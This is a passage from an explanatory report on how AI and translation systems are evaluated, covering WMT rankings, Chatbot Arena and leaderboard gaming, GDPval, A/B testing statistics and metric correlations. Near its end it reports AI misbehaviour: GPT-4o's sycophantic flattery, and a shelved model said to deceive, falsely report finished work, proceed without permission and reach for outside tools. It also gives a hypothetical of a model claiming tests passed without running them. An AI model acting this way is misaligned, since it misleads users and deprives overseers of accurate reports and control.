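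| Human translation | none | 78.5 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 | 2 |
| CommandA | 8.6 | 74.0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 | 4 |
| UvA-MT | 4.2 | 29.0 | 10 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 | 11–16 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 | 11–16 |

The likely cause is that so many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Metrics that don't take the target language as an input can't penalise this, so a fluent translation into the wrong variety may score highly. This probably made the shortlist worse too. CommandA came third with raters despite an AutoRank of 8.6, so the 20 or so systems that raters never saw could have included one that wrote good Egyptian Arabic.

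### Where human translators finish

In 2025, human translations reached the top cluster in six of the 15 language pairs that included them. In 2024, they did so in seven of 11, according to *Findings of the WMT2024 General MT Task* (2024). The languages differed between the two years, and the organisers chose harder texts in 2025, so the fall may not be a trend.

The results also vary widely by language. For English–Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best machine 77.6. For English–Russian, nine systems had higher average scores than the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues note that professional translators produced the human versions without the checking that a published novel or a sworn translation receives, and that the raters' tastes may have affected the scores. A system that outscores one agency's translation is therefore not necessarily better than the best human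 translators.

The winner can also depend on the rating method. Popov and colleagues compared three evaluations of the same English–Russian translations, and each had a different winner by error penalties. The human translation won in WMT's own ratings, Claude 3.5 in the in-house raters', and a system called Dubformer in the professional linguists'. The evaluations disagreed even though the linguists' ratings showed statistically significant differences between all the entries. A significance test can show that a difference would probably reappear if the same sort of raters judged more segments in the same way, but not that different raters would agree.

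### WMT26

In 2026 the organisers stopped using metrics to shortlist systems for human evaluation. WMT (2026) announced that people would judge every team's main submission unless it was obviously broken, with no preliminary automatic ranking. The plan covered 23 language pairs, many of them without a human reference. *Pterodactyl* (2026) notes that raters used Contrastive ESA, which shows them several translations side by side, for the first time at WMT. Machine Translate's conference listing, *WMT26*, gives the findings paper's subtitle as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

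One of the participating teams has recalculated the results from the released judgments. In Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, the rankings cover 44 systems in 16 of the language pairs. The team had entered translations of its own, under the name PseudoRef, by choosing among the outputs of seven language models. Some places changed a great deal depending on how the team averaged the scores:

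| Entry | Rank, averaging over segments | Rank, averaging over documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 1 | 1 |
| Machine translation edited by a person | 8 | 2 |
| PseudoRef | 13 | 20 |

The two methods give different results because documents vary in length. A software document could contain up to 37 segments, while a speech transcript counted as one segment. If a system scores 90 on each of 25 segments from one software document and 60 on one speech transcript, its average is 88.8 over segments and 75 over documents. In the part of the evaluation that included PseudoRef, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents, and PseudoRef did worst on speech. Both averages are valid, but a software company might care more about the segment average and a subtitling company about the document average.

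Kanojia and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, but the recount put their own entry only 13th or 20th, which is not a flattering result. Chance also affects these ranks. When the team repeatedly resampled the segments, PseudoRef's rank by segments fell between 11th and 15th in 95% of the samples.

Human translators ranked first, but this is weak evidence of a recovery from 2025. Human translations were available in only six of the 16 pairs, and raters judged different segments for different systems, so the overall averages aren't directly comparable. On identical segments, which give the fairest comparisons, translation from scratch beat PseudoRef by 5.7 points. The score differences between PseudoRef and each of the six strongest machine entries, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, fell within a range of about three points.

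Automatic rankings still differed from human ones. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a new metric gave edited machine translation an average rank of 1.3 across language pairs, the best of any entry, and human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3. Its developers left it to the human evaluation to show whether the metric was right to reward polish. Raters preferred translation from scratch, which suggests that the metric was at least partly wrong. Kanojia and colleagues found another reversal when they compared systems' output with machine-made references of their own. GPT-5.5, which had written 23% of those references, came first by overlap with them but eighth with raters.

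### Ranking by public vote

WMT pays raters to mark errors in prepared texts, while Chatbot Arena lets anyone judge answers to their own questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It later became a company called LMArena, which was renamed Arena in early 2026.

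Visitors choose the requests, so developers can't prepare for a fixed test, and the votes cover many more subjects than a paid study could. But nobody checks whether voters have read both answers or know the subject. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students recheck a sample of votes, looking up facts where necessary. The students agreed with the original voters 72–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. This suggests that votes on ordinary requests are fairly reliable, although the models in the sample weren't closely matched.

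No pair of models meets often enough for the site to rank them all by direct comparison. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a single rating, *R*, and predicts the chance that A beats B from the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If one system is rated d points above another, its chance of winning a vote between them is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings give a chance of 1/2, and a gap of 35 points gives about 1/1.82, or 55%. Adding 100 points to every rating would change nothing, because the chances depend only on the differences between ratings.

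The model can also compare systems that were never matched directly. If A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 35, A leads C by 70 and should beat C 60% of the time. This assumes that one number describes a system's strength against every opponent. The model therefore can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If the margins were equal, it would give all three the same rating.

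A rating also depends on what visitors ask. Suppose model A wins 70% of programming comparisons against model B and 40% of all others. If half the requests are about programming, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 rating points. If only a fifth are about programming, A wins 46% and trails B. Arena therefore publishes separate rankings for categories such as coding and difficult requests, which are more useful to people who know what they will use a model for.

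### Style, and a model made for voters

The earlier analysis of web-search votes showed that voters tend to favour long answers. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, who worked on the site, tried to separate this preference from the rest of a model's appeal. They added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They could then estimate how much each difference affects votes and what rating each model would have if its answers matched its opponents' in all four.

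Length mattered far more than the other three factors. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The site made the corrected ratings its default in 2025.

Style control may remove credit that a longer answer deserves for an extra useful step, and it doesn't correct for any style that the four terms don't measure, such as confidence or flattery. The corrected ranking is probably closer to what most people mean by quality, but it estimates how voters would have chosen between answers they never saw.

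In April 2025, Meta showed how much a developer could gain by designing a model for voters. It announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, which placed it second. The rating belonged to an "experimental" chat version that differed from the one Meta had released to the public. The experimental model's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tested the public model, which ranked about 32nd.

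People really did prefer the experimental model, and if quality is just what people prefer, it was the better chatbot. The ranking misled readers because they couldn't download the model that was ranked.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a wider complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The site let developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. The researchers, several of whom worked for the AI company Cohere, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's comparison data, while 83 open-weight models combined had received less than a third.

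Testing many versions of a model and keeping the highest rating can inflate the result even when all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, a rating typically differs from its true value by about six points by chance. The highest-rated of 27 identical models would therefore be rated about 13 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues saw this kind of noise when they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069.

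A 13-point lead means winning only 52% of comparisons, but it can move a model up several places near the top of the table. The lead would fade if the published model collected enough new votes and the site didn't count the old ones. The 27 versions weren't identical, so testing them shows a developer which style voters like, and much of the real advantage may come from that.

The paper also tested whether developers can use data from the site to score higher on it. Raising the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

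The site's operators replied that every developer could test models privately, that the rules weren't unfair just because one company chose to submit more models, and that the site was partly meant to help developers learn what people prefer. They disputed some of the paper's figures on open models. They also objected that an LLM judge, not human voters, decides ArenaHard results, so the gain there might not carry over to the public ranking.

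That last objection is sound, and the experiment doesn't show how many Arena points the data adds. The defence of private testing is weaker. Letting everyone enter unlimited versions still favours companies that can afford to build 27 of them, and readers can't allow for the selection unless the site publishes the number tested. The company's position has also become more delicate since it began selling evaluation services to the developers it ranks.

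### Experts comparing professional work

Public voters are poor judges of a legal brief or a nursing plan, so OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses experts instead. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set tasks from their own work and supplied their own solutions. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the typical task took a professional about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the professional's, without being told which was which.

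The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Even allowing for OpenAI's interest in the results, this is very fast progress on work that people are paid to do.

A score that adds wins and ties does not show how often the model won. A model whose work experts always judged as good as the professional's would score 100% without winning any comparisons. If 20 points of an 83% score were ties, the model would have won 63% of comparisons and lost 17%. Counting each tie as half a win, as the script study in *RARE* did, would give 73%.

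Experts also disagree with each other. In the original study, two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automatic grader matched an expert 66% of the time. By that measure the grader looks almost as good as a person, which has encouraged others to replace experts with automatic graders. For example, Artificial Analysis publishes a ranking called GDPval-AA that uses GDPval's public tasks but has an LLM judge choose the better output. Despite the similar name, its results shouldn't be treated as the same evidence as GDPval's expert judgments.

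Appearance may matter to professionals as well as to the public. OpenAI noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Good slide layout is part of a consultant's job, so rewarding it isn't necessarily a bias. But an expert comparing two finished files may not spend long enough to find a wrong figure in a spreadsheet that took seven hours to build.

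### How many votes are enough

Whoever the judges are, it takes a surprising number of votes to separate two strong systems. Suppose that people would choose A over B 55% of the time if everyone voted. A researcher wants a test that declares a difference between two equal systems only 5% of the time, which is the significance level, and detects A's real lead 80% of the time, which is the test's power. For a true win rate of *p*, the number of votes needed is approximately:

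*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p* at 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.96 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the researcher needs about 780 votes. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number:

| True win rate | Lead in Arena points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
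| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

These figures assume that every vote is independent and picks a winner. If a third of voters declare a tie and the researcher discards those votes, finding a 55% preference takes nearly 1,200 votes. A researcher also learns less from fifty votes by one person than from one vote each by fifty people, because one person's tastes affect all fifty votes.

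Most human evaluations are far smaller. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined experiments across language research and concluded that the usual design for human ratings had too little statistical power to detect the small differences researchers often study. Such a study can easily miss a real improvement, and a team might then abandon a better system because the result was "not significant".

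Small studies also exaggerate the improvements they find. With 100 votes, A needs at least 61 wins for a significant result. If its true win rate is 55%, it will get that many only about one time in seven, and its measured lead over an even split will then be at least 11 points, more than twice the real lead of five. If only significant results are published, readers will see large gains that later tests fail to reproduce.

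More votes reduce this kind of error, but they don't correct for a shared preference for long answers or a mistake that most judges miss. Arena can collect enough votes to distinguish models that are a few points apart, but GDPval's experts are too expensive to collect that many judgments. If each of GDPval's 220 public tasks gave one independent comparison with no ties, a model would need a true win rate of about 59% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting its lead.

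## Testing with people before release

Arena and GDPval mostly help people choose between models. A developer must instead decide whether a new version, the candidate, should replace the one people already use. In a blind side-by-side test, raters compare outputs from the two versions without knowing which is which. In a live A/B test, a small random share of users gets the candidate, and the developer compares their responses with those of users who still have the current version.

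Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and its developers have retrained it to write more clearly. They may have used automatic scores to choose among several candidate versions, a practice that Kocmi and others tested for translation in 2021. They would normally run the side-by-side test next, because it doesn't expose customers to the candidate's mistakes.

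### Comparing two versions side by side

The developers begin with a random sample of last month's questions, with personal details removed. They leave out any questions used in retraining, because the candidate may have learned the answers. A random sample will contain few questions about overdoses or pregnancy, so they add a set of these and analyse it separately. Each version answers every question once, because picking the candidate's best answer out of five would make it look better than it would be for customers.

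A computer shuffles the order of the two answers and hides the versions' names, but raters may still learn to recognise the candidate version, for example if its answers always end with a question.

The usual measure is the win rate. Suppose raters compare the two versions' answers to 800 questions, preferring the candidate on 380 and the current version on 300, with 120 ties. Counting a tie as half a win, the candidate's win rate is (380 + 60) / 800, or 55%. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 380 to 300 would happen about twice in a thousand tests.

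The candidate could win by this margin and still recommend a dangerous dose. Raters often miss errors in confident answers, so the developers ask pharmacists to check its answers separately. They agree in advance that one dangerous dose will block the release, whatever the win rate. They also set the number of questions at 800 before they start, so that nobody can end the test early while the candidate happens to be ahead.

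### Giving the candidate to some users

Raters in a side-by-side test compare answers to other people's questions, usually for a single turn of conversation. A live test shows how people respond when they ask their own questions and the conversation continues.

Software assigns each customer at random to one of two groups, called arms, and keeps them there throughout the test. Assigning each message separately could switch versions in the middle of a conversation, and would not show whether the candidate makes customers more likely to return. Both arms run over the same dates because customers ask different questions during flu season.

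The developers then choose a main measure:

| Measure | How developers collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Some users see two answers and pick one | Users judge a single reply, not how the advice turns out |
| Thumbs-up | Users click a button under an answer | Many people never click, and those who do may not be typical |
| Return visits | Software records who comes back on a later day | People may return because the first answer didn't help |

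Testers need to choose which measures will count before seeing any results, because tracking many measures, like comparing many pairs of systems at WMT, produces some "significant" differences by chance.

To limit harm, developers might give the new version to 1% of customers at first and add more only if nothing goes wrong. They also set limits on other measures, often called guardrails. For example, the software could return everyone to the current version if complaints about unsafe advice rose above a fixed rate.

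The number of users needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose 10% of customers give at least one thumbs-up during the test, and the developers want to detect a rise to 10.5%. For a true share of *p*₁ in one arm and *p*₂ in the other, a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of users in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

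The first term is 7.84. The terms in square brackets are 0.090 and 0.094, and the difference of 0.005 squared is 0.000025. The result is about 58,000 users per arm, or 116,000 in total. Smaller improvements need far more:

| Share of users giving a thumbs-up | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |
| 10% to 10.5% | 58,000 |
| 10% to 10.1% | 1.4 million |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a test with 116,000 people would have involved about one user in 4,300. A pharmacy chatbot with 20,000 new customers a month would need almost six months to reach that many people. Small developers therefore have to rely more on side-by-side tests, in which every vote compares two versions directly.

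A test large enough to detect a small rise in approval can still miss a rare harm. If none of the 58,000 users with the candidate received a dangerous answer, the true rate could be as high as about one in 19,000, at 95% confidence. Among 500 million users, that would be about 26,000 people.

The developers also need a rule for when to stop the test. If they check the results ten times at regular intervals and stop at the first difference that passes the 5% threshold, they will find a false difference between two identical versions about 19% of the time. They can keep this risk at 5% by analysing the results only once, after a fixed number of users, or by using a stricter threshold at every check, which is about 1% for ten checks. They can still stop the test at any time if it is harming users.

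### What companies have reported

Companies sometimes publish the results of these tests when they launch a model. Before releasing Grok 4.1, xAI combined the two methods. From 1 to 14 November 2025, it gave unannounced preliminary versions to a growing share of users and ran blind pairwise comparisons on live traffic. The new model won 64.78% of its comparisons with the previous one. With 10,000 votes, the margin of error would have been almost one percentage point, so the decimals mean little unless the test collected far more votes than that.

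A win rate also depends on the opponent. On Arena, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering led the best model from another company by 31 points, equivalent to winning about 54% of votes. Beating the previous version is a good reason to replace it, but doesn't show how a model compares with its competitors.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that early users of its programming tool Claude Code preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time. The users found that the new model was better at reading the surrounding code before changing it. That explanation is useful because a programmer can check it. A preference alone might partly reflect enthusiasm for a new model if users know which one they have.

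Some testing before release is less formal. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes giving a small group of customers access to Claude Opus 4.6 a few days early, to try it on their own work and find where it failed. These customers are not a random sample, so their opinions can't give a reliable win rate for all users, but they may discover problems that nobody thought to measure.

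### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used most of these methods before it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, but still released a version that it withdrew within days. The fault was sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to win people's approval instead of improving the answers. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and later that week in a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, adds details.

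The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

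Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, did best when OpenAI tried them on users. The checks gave conflicting results:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, with some tests on health and suicide | HH was among the best candidates |
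| Live A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testing | Staff talking to the model and judging its behaviour | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

The accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned of the problem. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. If the employees' account is right, the testers had identified the problem more precisely than OpenAI's account suggests.

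OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and users' approval against a few experts' impressions. It released the update because users liked it, a decision it described in its fuller post as "the wrong call".

The decision was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and notes that it can be very hard to diagnose a model that just seems strange. A company that stopped a release over every vague complaint might never release anything. But a specific complaint about flattery was easy to investigate. Staff could have given both versions a set of bad business plans and counted how often each praised them.

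The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. In one example from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a user jokingly proposed a cafe for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the company had decided the update wasn't acceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

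A larger A/B test would not have prevented the mistake. As far as anyone has reported, the test correctly showed that users liked HH, so more users would only have made the measure of their approval more precise. Thumbs-up clicks were also a poor independent check, because OpenAI had just added them to the model's training. OpenAI's two posts don't give the test's size, limits on harm or stopping rule, so outsiders can't judge how well the company ran it.

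OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality block a release, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the A/B results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These are sensible changes, though letting impressions block a release gives a few employees' taste more influence over what millions of people use.

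GG, the version that OpenAI restored, had problems too. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions, so it can't reveal a fault they share. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. In principle, each could have been a little more flattering than the last and still have been preferred in its A/B test. Comparing each candidate with a much older version as well would make this gradual change easier to notice.

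### Short-term approval and long-term benefit

In its first post, OpenAI blamed the failure on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. A compliment may please a user and lead them to put their savings into a bad business. The A/B test records the user's thumbs-up but finishes before the business fails.

The GPT-4o case is only partial evidence for this explanation. Users complained within two days, too soon to show any long-term effect, and the most vocal users may not have been typical. But their complaints show that a version can win an A/B test and still behave in ways its developer considers unacceptable.

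The measures make the problem worse. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the number of people who came back each day or week as an important measure. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, since people tend to abandon a useless tool. But people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back, and their visits are counted as successes in the daily total too.

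OpenAI already had some reason to be cautious. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But the MIT Media Lab notes that these correlations don't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. People who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

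The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of them, and individual cases can't show how often a chatbot caused a crisis. But they do show which users an average might hide. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 41 people in a test arm of 58,000. Even if a candidate model upset all of them, the overall thumbs-up rate would fall by at most 0.07 percentage points, much less than the half-point rise the test was designed to detect.

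GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and a team including Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This goal gave staff a reason to favour candidate models that brought people back, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't show that it made later models worse.

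Developers could measure longer-term benefit by keeping a random group of users on the old version for several months and then asking both groups how the advice turned out. The pharmacy, for example, could ask whether customers had taken their medicine correctly. Such a test is slow, and with five major updates a year, another update would often replace the candidate before a three-month follow-up ended. The results can also mislead if people whom the candidate served badly stop using the chatbot and don't answer the survey, because the remaining answers would come mostly from satisfied users. The developers would therefore have to follow up with everyone they assigned at the start, including people who had left.

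### When preference isn't enough

Some faults should stop a release no matter how much people like the model. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025, the safety tests that could block the launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but says it used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. In 2026, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before its own staff could use the model. The evaluation tested whether the model follows human intentions, and a poor result could block staff use.

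In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false reports of what it had or hadn't done. It also reports that the model continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

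An A/B test based on approval could easily miss these faults. A user who asks a model to fix a program and check the result may give a thumbs-up to the message "all tests passed", even if the model never ran the tests. To catch the false claim, someone has to compare the message with a record of what the model did.

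## Measuring whether an automatic score agrees with people

Developers often use automatic scores to choose among many versions of a model before they test one with people, as OpenAI's engineers did with HH. This works only if people would also judge the higher-scoring outputs to be better. To check this, researchers have people and a metric score the same outputs, then calculate how closely the two sets of scores agree. They call this meta-evaluation. The same scores can show almost perfect agreement under one formula and worse-than-chance agreement under another.

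### Systems and segments

WMT (2026) used human Contrastive ESA scores as the gold standard for its 2026 metrics competition, in which each metric had to predict those scores. It listed 21 language pairs after dropping English–Korean because it could not obtain human ratings. The scores for one language pair form a grid, with a row for each system and a column for each segment. Twenty systems and 500 segments would make 10,000 translations, each with a human score and a metric score.

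At the system level, researchers average each system's scores and compare the 20 human averages with the 20 metric averages. This shows whether the metric can be used to pick the better system. At the segment level, they compare scores for individual translations, which matters to a company that wants to use a metric to choose which translations a person should check before publication.

A metric can agree well with people at the system level but poorly at the segment level. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, reports that for translation into English, BLEU's correlations with human judgments were above 0.9 at the system level but below 0.5 at the segment level. BLEU's designers had expected its errors on single sentences to average out. Wei also suggests that a metric may penalise bad outputs but fail to distinguish average ones from good ones.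 Such a metric could still rank systems if the weaker ones produce more bad outputs, but it would be little help in choosing between two decent translations.

WMT also tests a finer level in a separate task, which compares the errors a program marks with those raters marked. It gives partial credit where the marked words overlap or the program gets the severity wrong.

### Five systems and an outlier

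Suppose that people and a metric have scored five translation systems, and that these are the averages:

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 0.80 |
| Q | 79 | 0.81 |
| R | 78 | 0.82 |
| S | 77 | 0.83 |
| T | 40 | 0.50 |

The metric puts the top four in exactly the wrong order, but gives T by far the lowest score, as people do. The commonest measure of agreement, Pearson's *r*, compares each score with its average. For human scores *h* and metric scores *m*, with averages *h̄* and *m̄*:

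*r* = Σ(*h* − *h̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √(Σ(*h* − *h̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²)

The human average is 70.8 and the metric average is 0.752. T is 30.8 below the first and 0.252 below the second, and the product of these differences adds 7.76 to the numerator. The other four add between 0.44 and 0.49 each, for a total of 9.65. The denominator is 9.75, so *r* is 0.99. The reversed order of the top four hardly affects the result, because all four are above both averages.

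Kendall's τ and pairwise accuracy ignore the size of the scores and use only their order. Both start by taking every possible pair of systems. If *C* is the number of pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people, and *D* the number it puts in the opposite order, then:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Pairwise accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Five systems make ten pairs. The metric orders the four pairs that include T correctly and the other six incorrectly, so its pairwise accuracy is 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its τ is −0.2. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two measures contain the same information.

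| Measure | All five systems | Without T |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's *r* | 0.99 | −1 |
| Kendall's τ | −0.2 | −1 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 40% | 0% |

Pearson's *r* depends on how well a metric reproduces the relative sizes of the gaps between systems, so one huge gap can outweigh several small ones. With τ and pairwise accuracy, misordering two systems that scored 80 and 79 counts as much as misordering two that scored 80 and 40. Which is more useful depends on the decision. A buyer who only wanted to avoid a terrible system could safely use this metric. A developer who used it to find the best system would choose S, which people ranked fourth, though only three points below the best.

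Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that the usual ways of judging metrics were highly sensitive to which translations researchers included. Outliers like T, in particular, often led to "falsely confident conclusions" about how well a metric worked. BLEU's original correlation of 0.99 came from five sets of translations, so it may be unreliable for the same reason.

Researchers can look for outliers with the median, which one extreme score barely affects. The median human score here is 78, and the systems are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 38 points away from it. The median of those distances is 1, which researchers multiply by 1.483 to get a unit comparable with a standard deviation. T is almost 26 of these units from the median, far beyond a common cut-off of 2.5, and every other system is within 1.4. Since the metric was right about T, it would be fairest to report the correlation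 both with and without T.

### The strongest systems

The organisers of WMT's metrics competition had found a related problem a year earlier. In their 2019 report, subtitled "Segment-level and strong MT systems pose big challenges", Ma, Wei and colleagues left out the weakest systems and recalculated the correlations between metric scores and human judgments. The correlations generally fell, and for some language pairs they became negative among the best few systems.

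This was worrying, because developers mostly need metrics to compare strong systems. But correlations among a few similar systems are erratic. A metric that ranked four systems at random would reverse the human order one time in 24, and the human order may itself be partly due to chance when the scores are so close. To show that the systems' strength is the cause, a researcher would need to test whether the metric does better on four lower-ranked systems whose scores are just as close.

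Mathur and colleagues also considered how developers decide whether to accept a new system. A developer might accept it only if its metric score rises by at least a certain amount. This rule can accept a system that people don't find significantly better (a type I error) or reject one that they do (a type II error). Imagine 100 new systems, of which people find 60 significantly better. A low threshold might accept 50 of those 60 and 15 of the other 40, resulting in 15 type I errors and 10 type II errors. A higher threshold might accept only 30 of the 60 and 5 of the 40, resulting in 5 type I errors and 30 type II errors. A correlation can't show which threshold is better, because that depends on whether a useless release does more harm than a missed improvement.

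### Which system to ship

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021), by Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues at Microsoft, was the largest study of pairwise decisions at the time. It used 2.3 million human judgments of single sentences, covering 4,380 systems and about a hundred languages. The researchers formed 3,344 pairs of systems and counted how often each metric gave the higher score to the system that people had rated higher. BLEU did so for 74.6% of the pairs, and COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, did so for 83.4%.

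Many of those pairs were so close that the human ratings didn't differ significantly either. On the pairs where they did, COMET was right more than 95% of the time and BLEU just under 90%. A metric's accuracy therefore depends partly on the systems being tested, and will look worse when they are all close in quality than when a few are poor.

Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues concluded that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad decisions about which to deploy. For example, a company that sends a candidate to human raters only after its BLEU score has risen will never learn about improvements that BLEU misses. Errors also accumulate over several releases. If the decisions were independent, a team using BLEU would get five in a row right only 23% of the time, and a team using COMET 40% of the time. COMET is clearly better, but neither figure would justify a year of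 updates without human evaluation.

### Close calls and ties

In the five-system example, pairwise accuracy treats the one-point gap between P and Q as real, although it might disappear if people rated another hundred segments. A metric that gets the order of two such close systems wrong has made only a small mistake. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) accounts for this by comparing how confident we can be that one system is better than the other from the human ratings and from the metric's scores.

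The confidence comes from a permutation test. A computer takes two systems' scores on each segment, swaps them at random and recalculates the difference between the systems' averages. After thousands of repetitions, the share of shuffles in which P leads Q by at least as much as it really did is the *p*-value. A value near 0 means that P is clearly better, a value near 1 means that Q is clearly better, and 0.5 means that the scores favour neither. The computer does this once with the human scores, to get *p*ᴴ, and once with the metric's, to get *p*ᴹ. SPA is then an average over all pairs of systems:

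SPA = average of (1 − |*p*ᴴ − *p*ᴹ|)

The five averages aren't enough to calculate SPA, because it depends on the individual segments. Suppose that for each of the six pairs among the top four, the human *p*-value is 0.3 and the metric's is 0.7. The human scores are weak evidence for one system and the metric's scores are weak evidence for the other, so each pair scores 0.6 instead of 0. If the four pairs with T score 1, SPA is 0.76. If the *p*-values for the top four were instead 0.01 and 0.99, which is strong evidence in opposite directions, SPA would be 0.41, almost the same as the pairwise accuracy.

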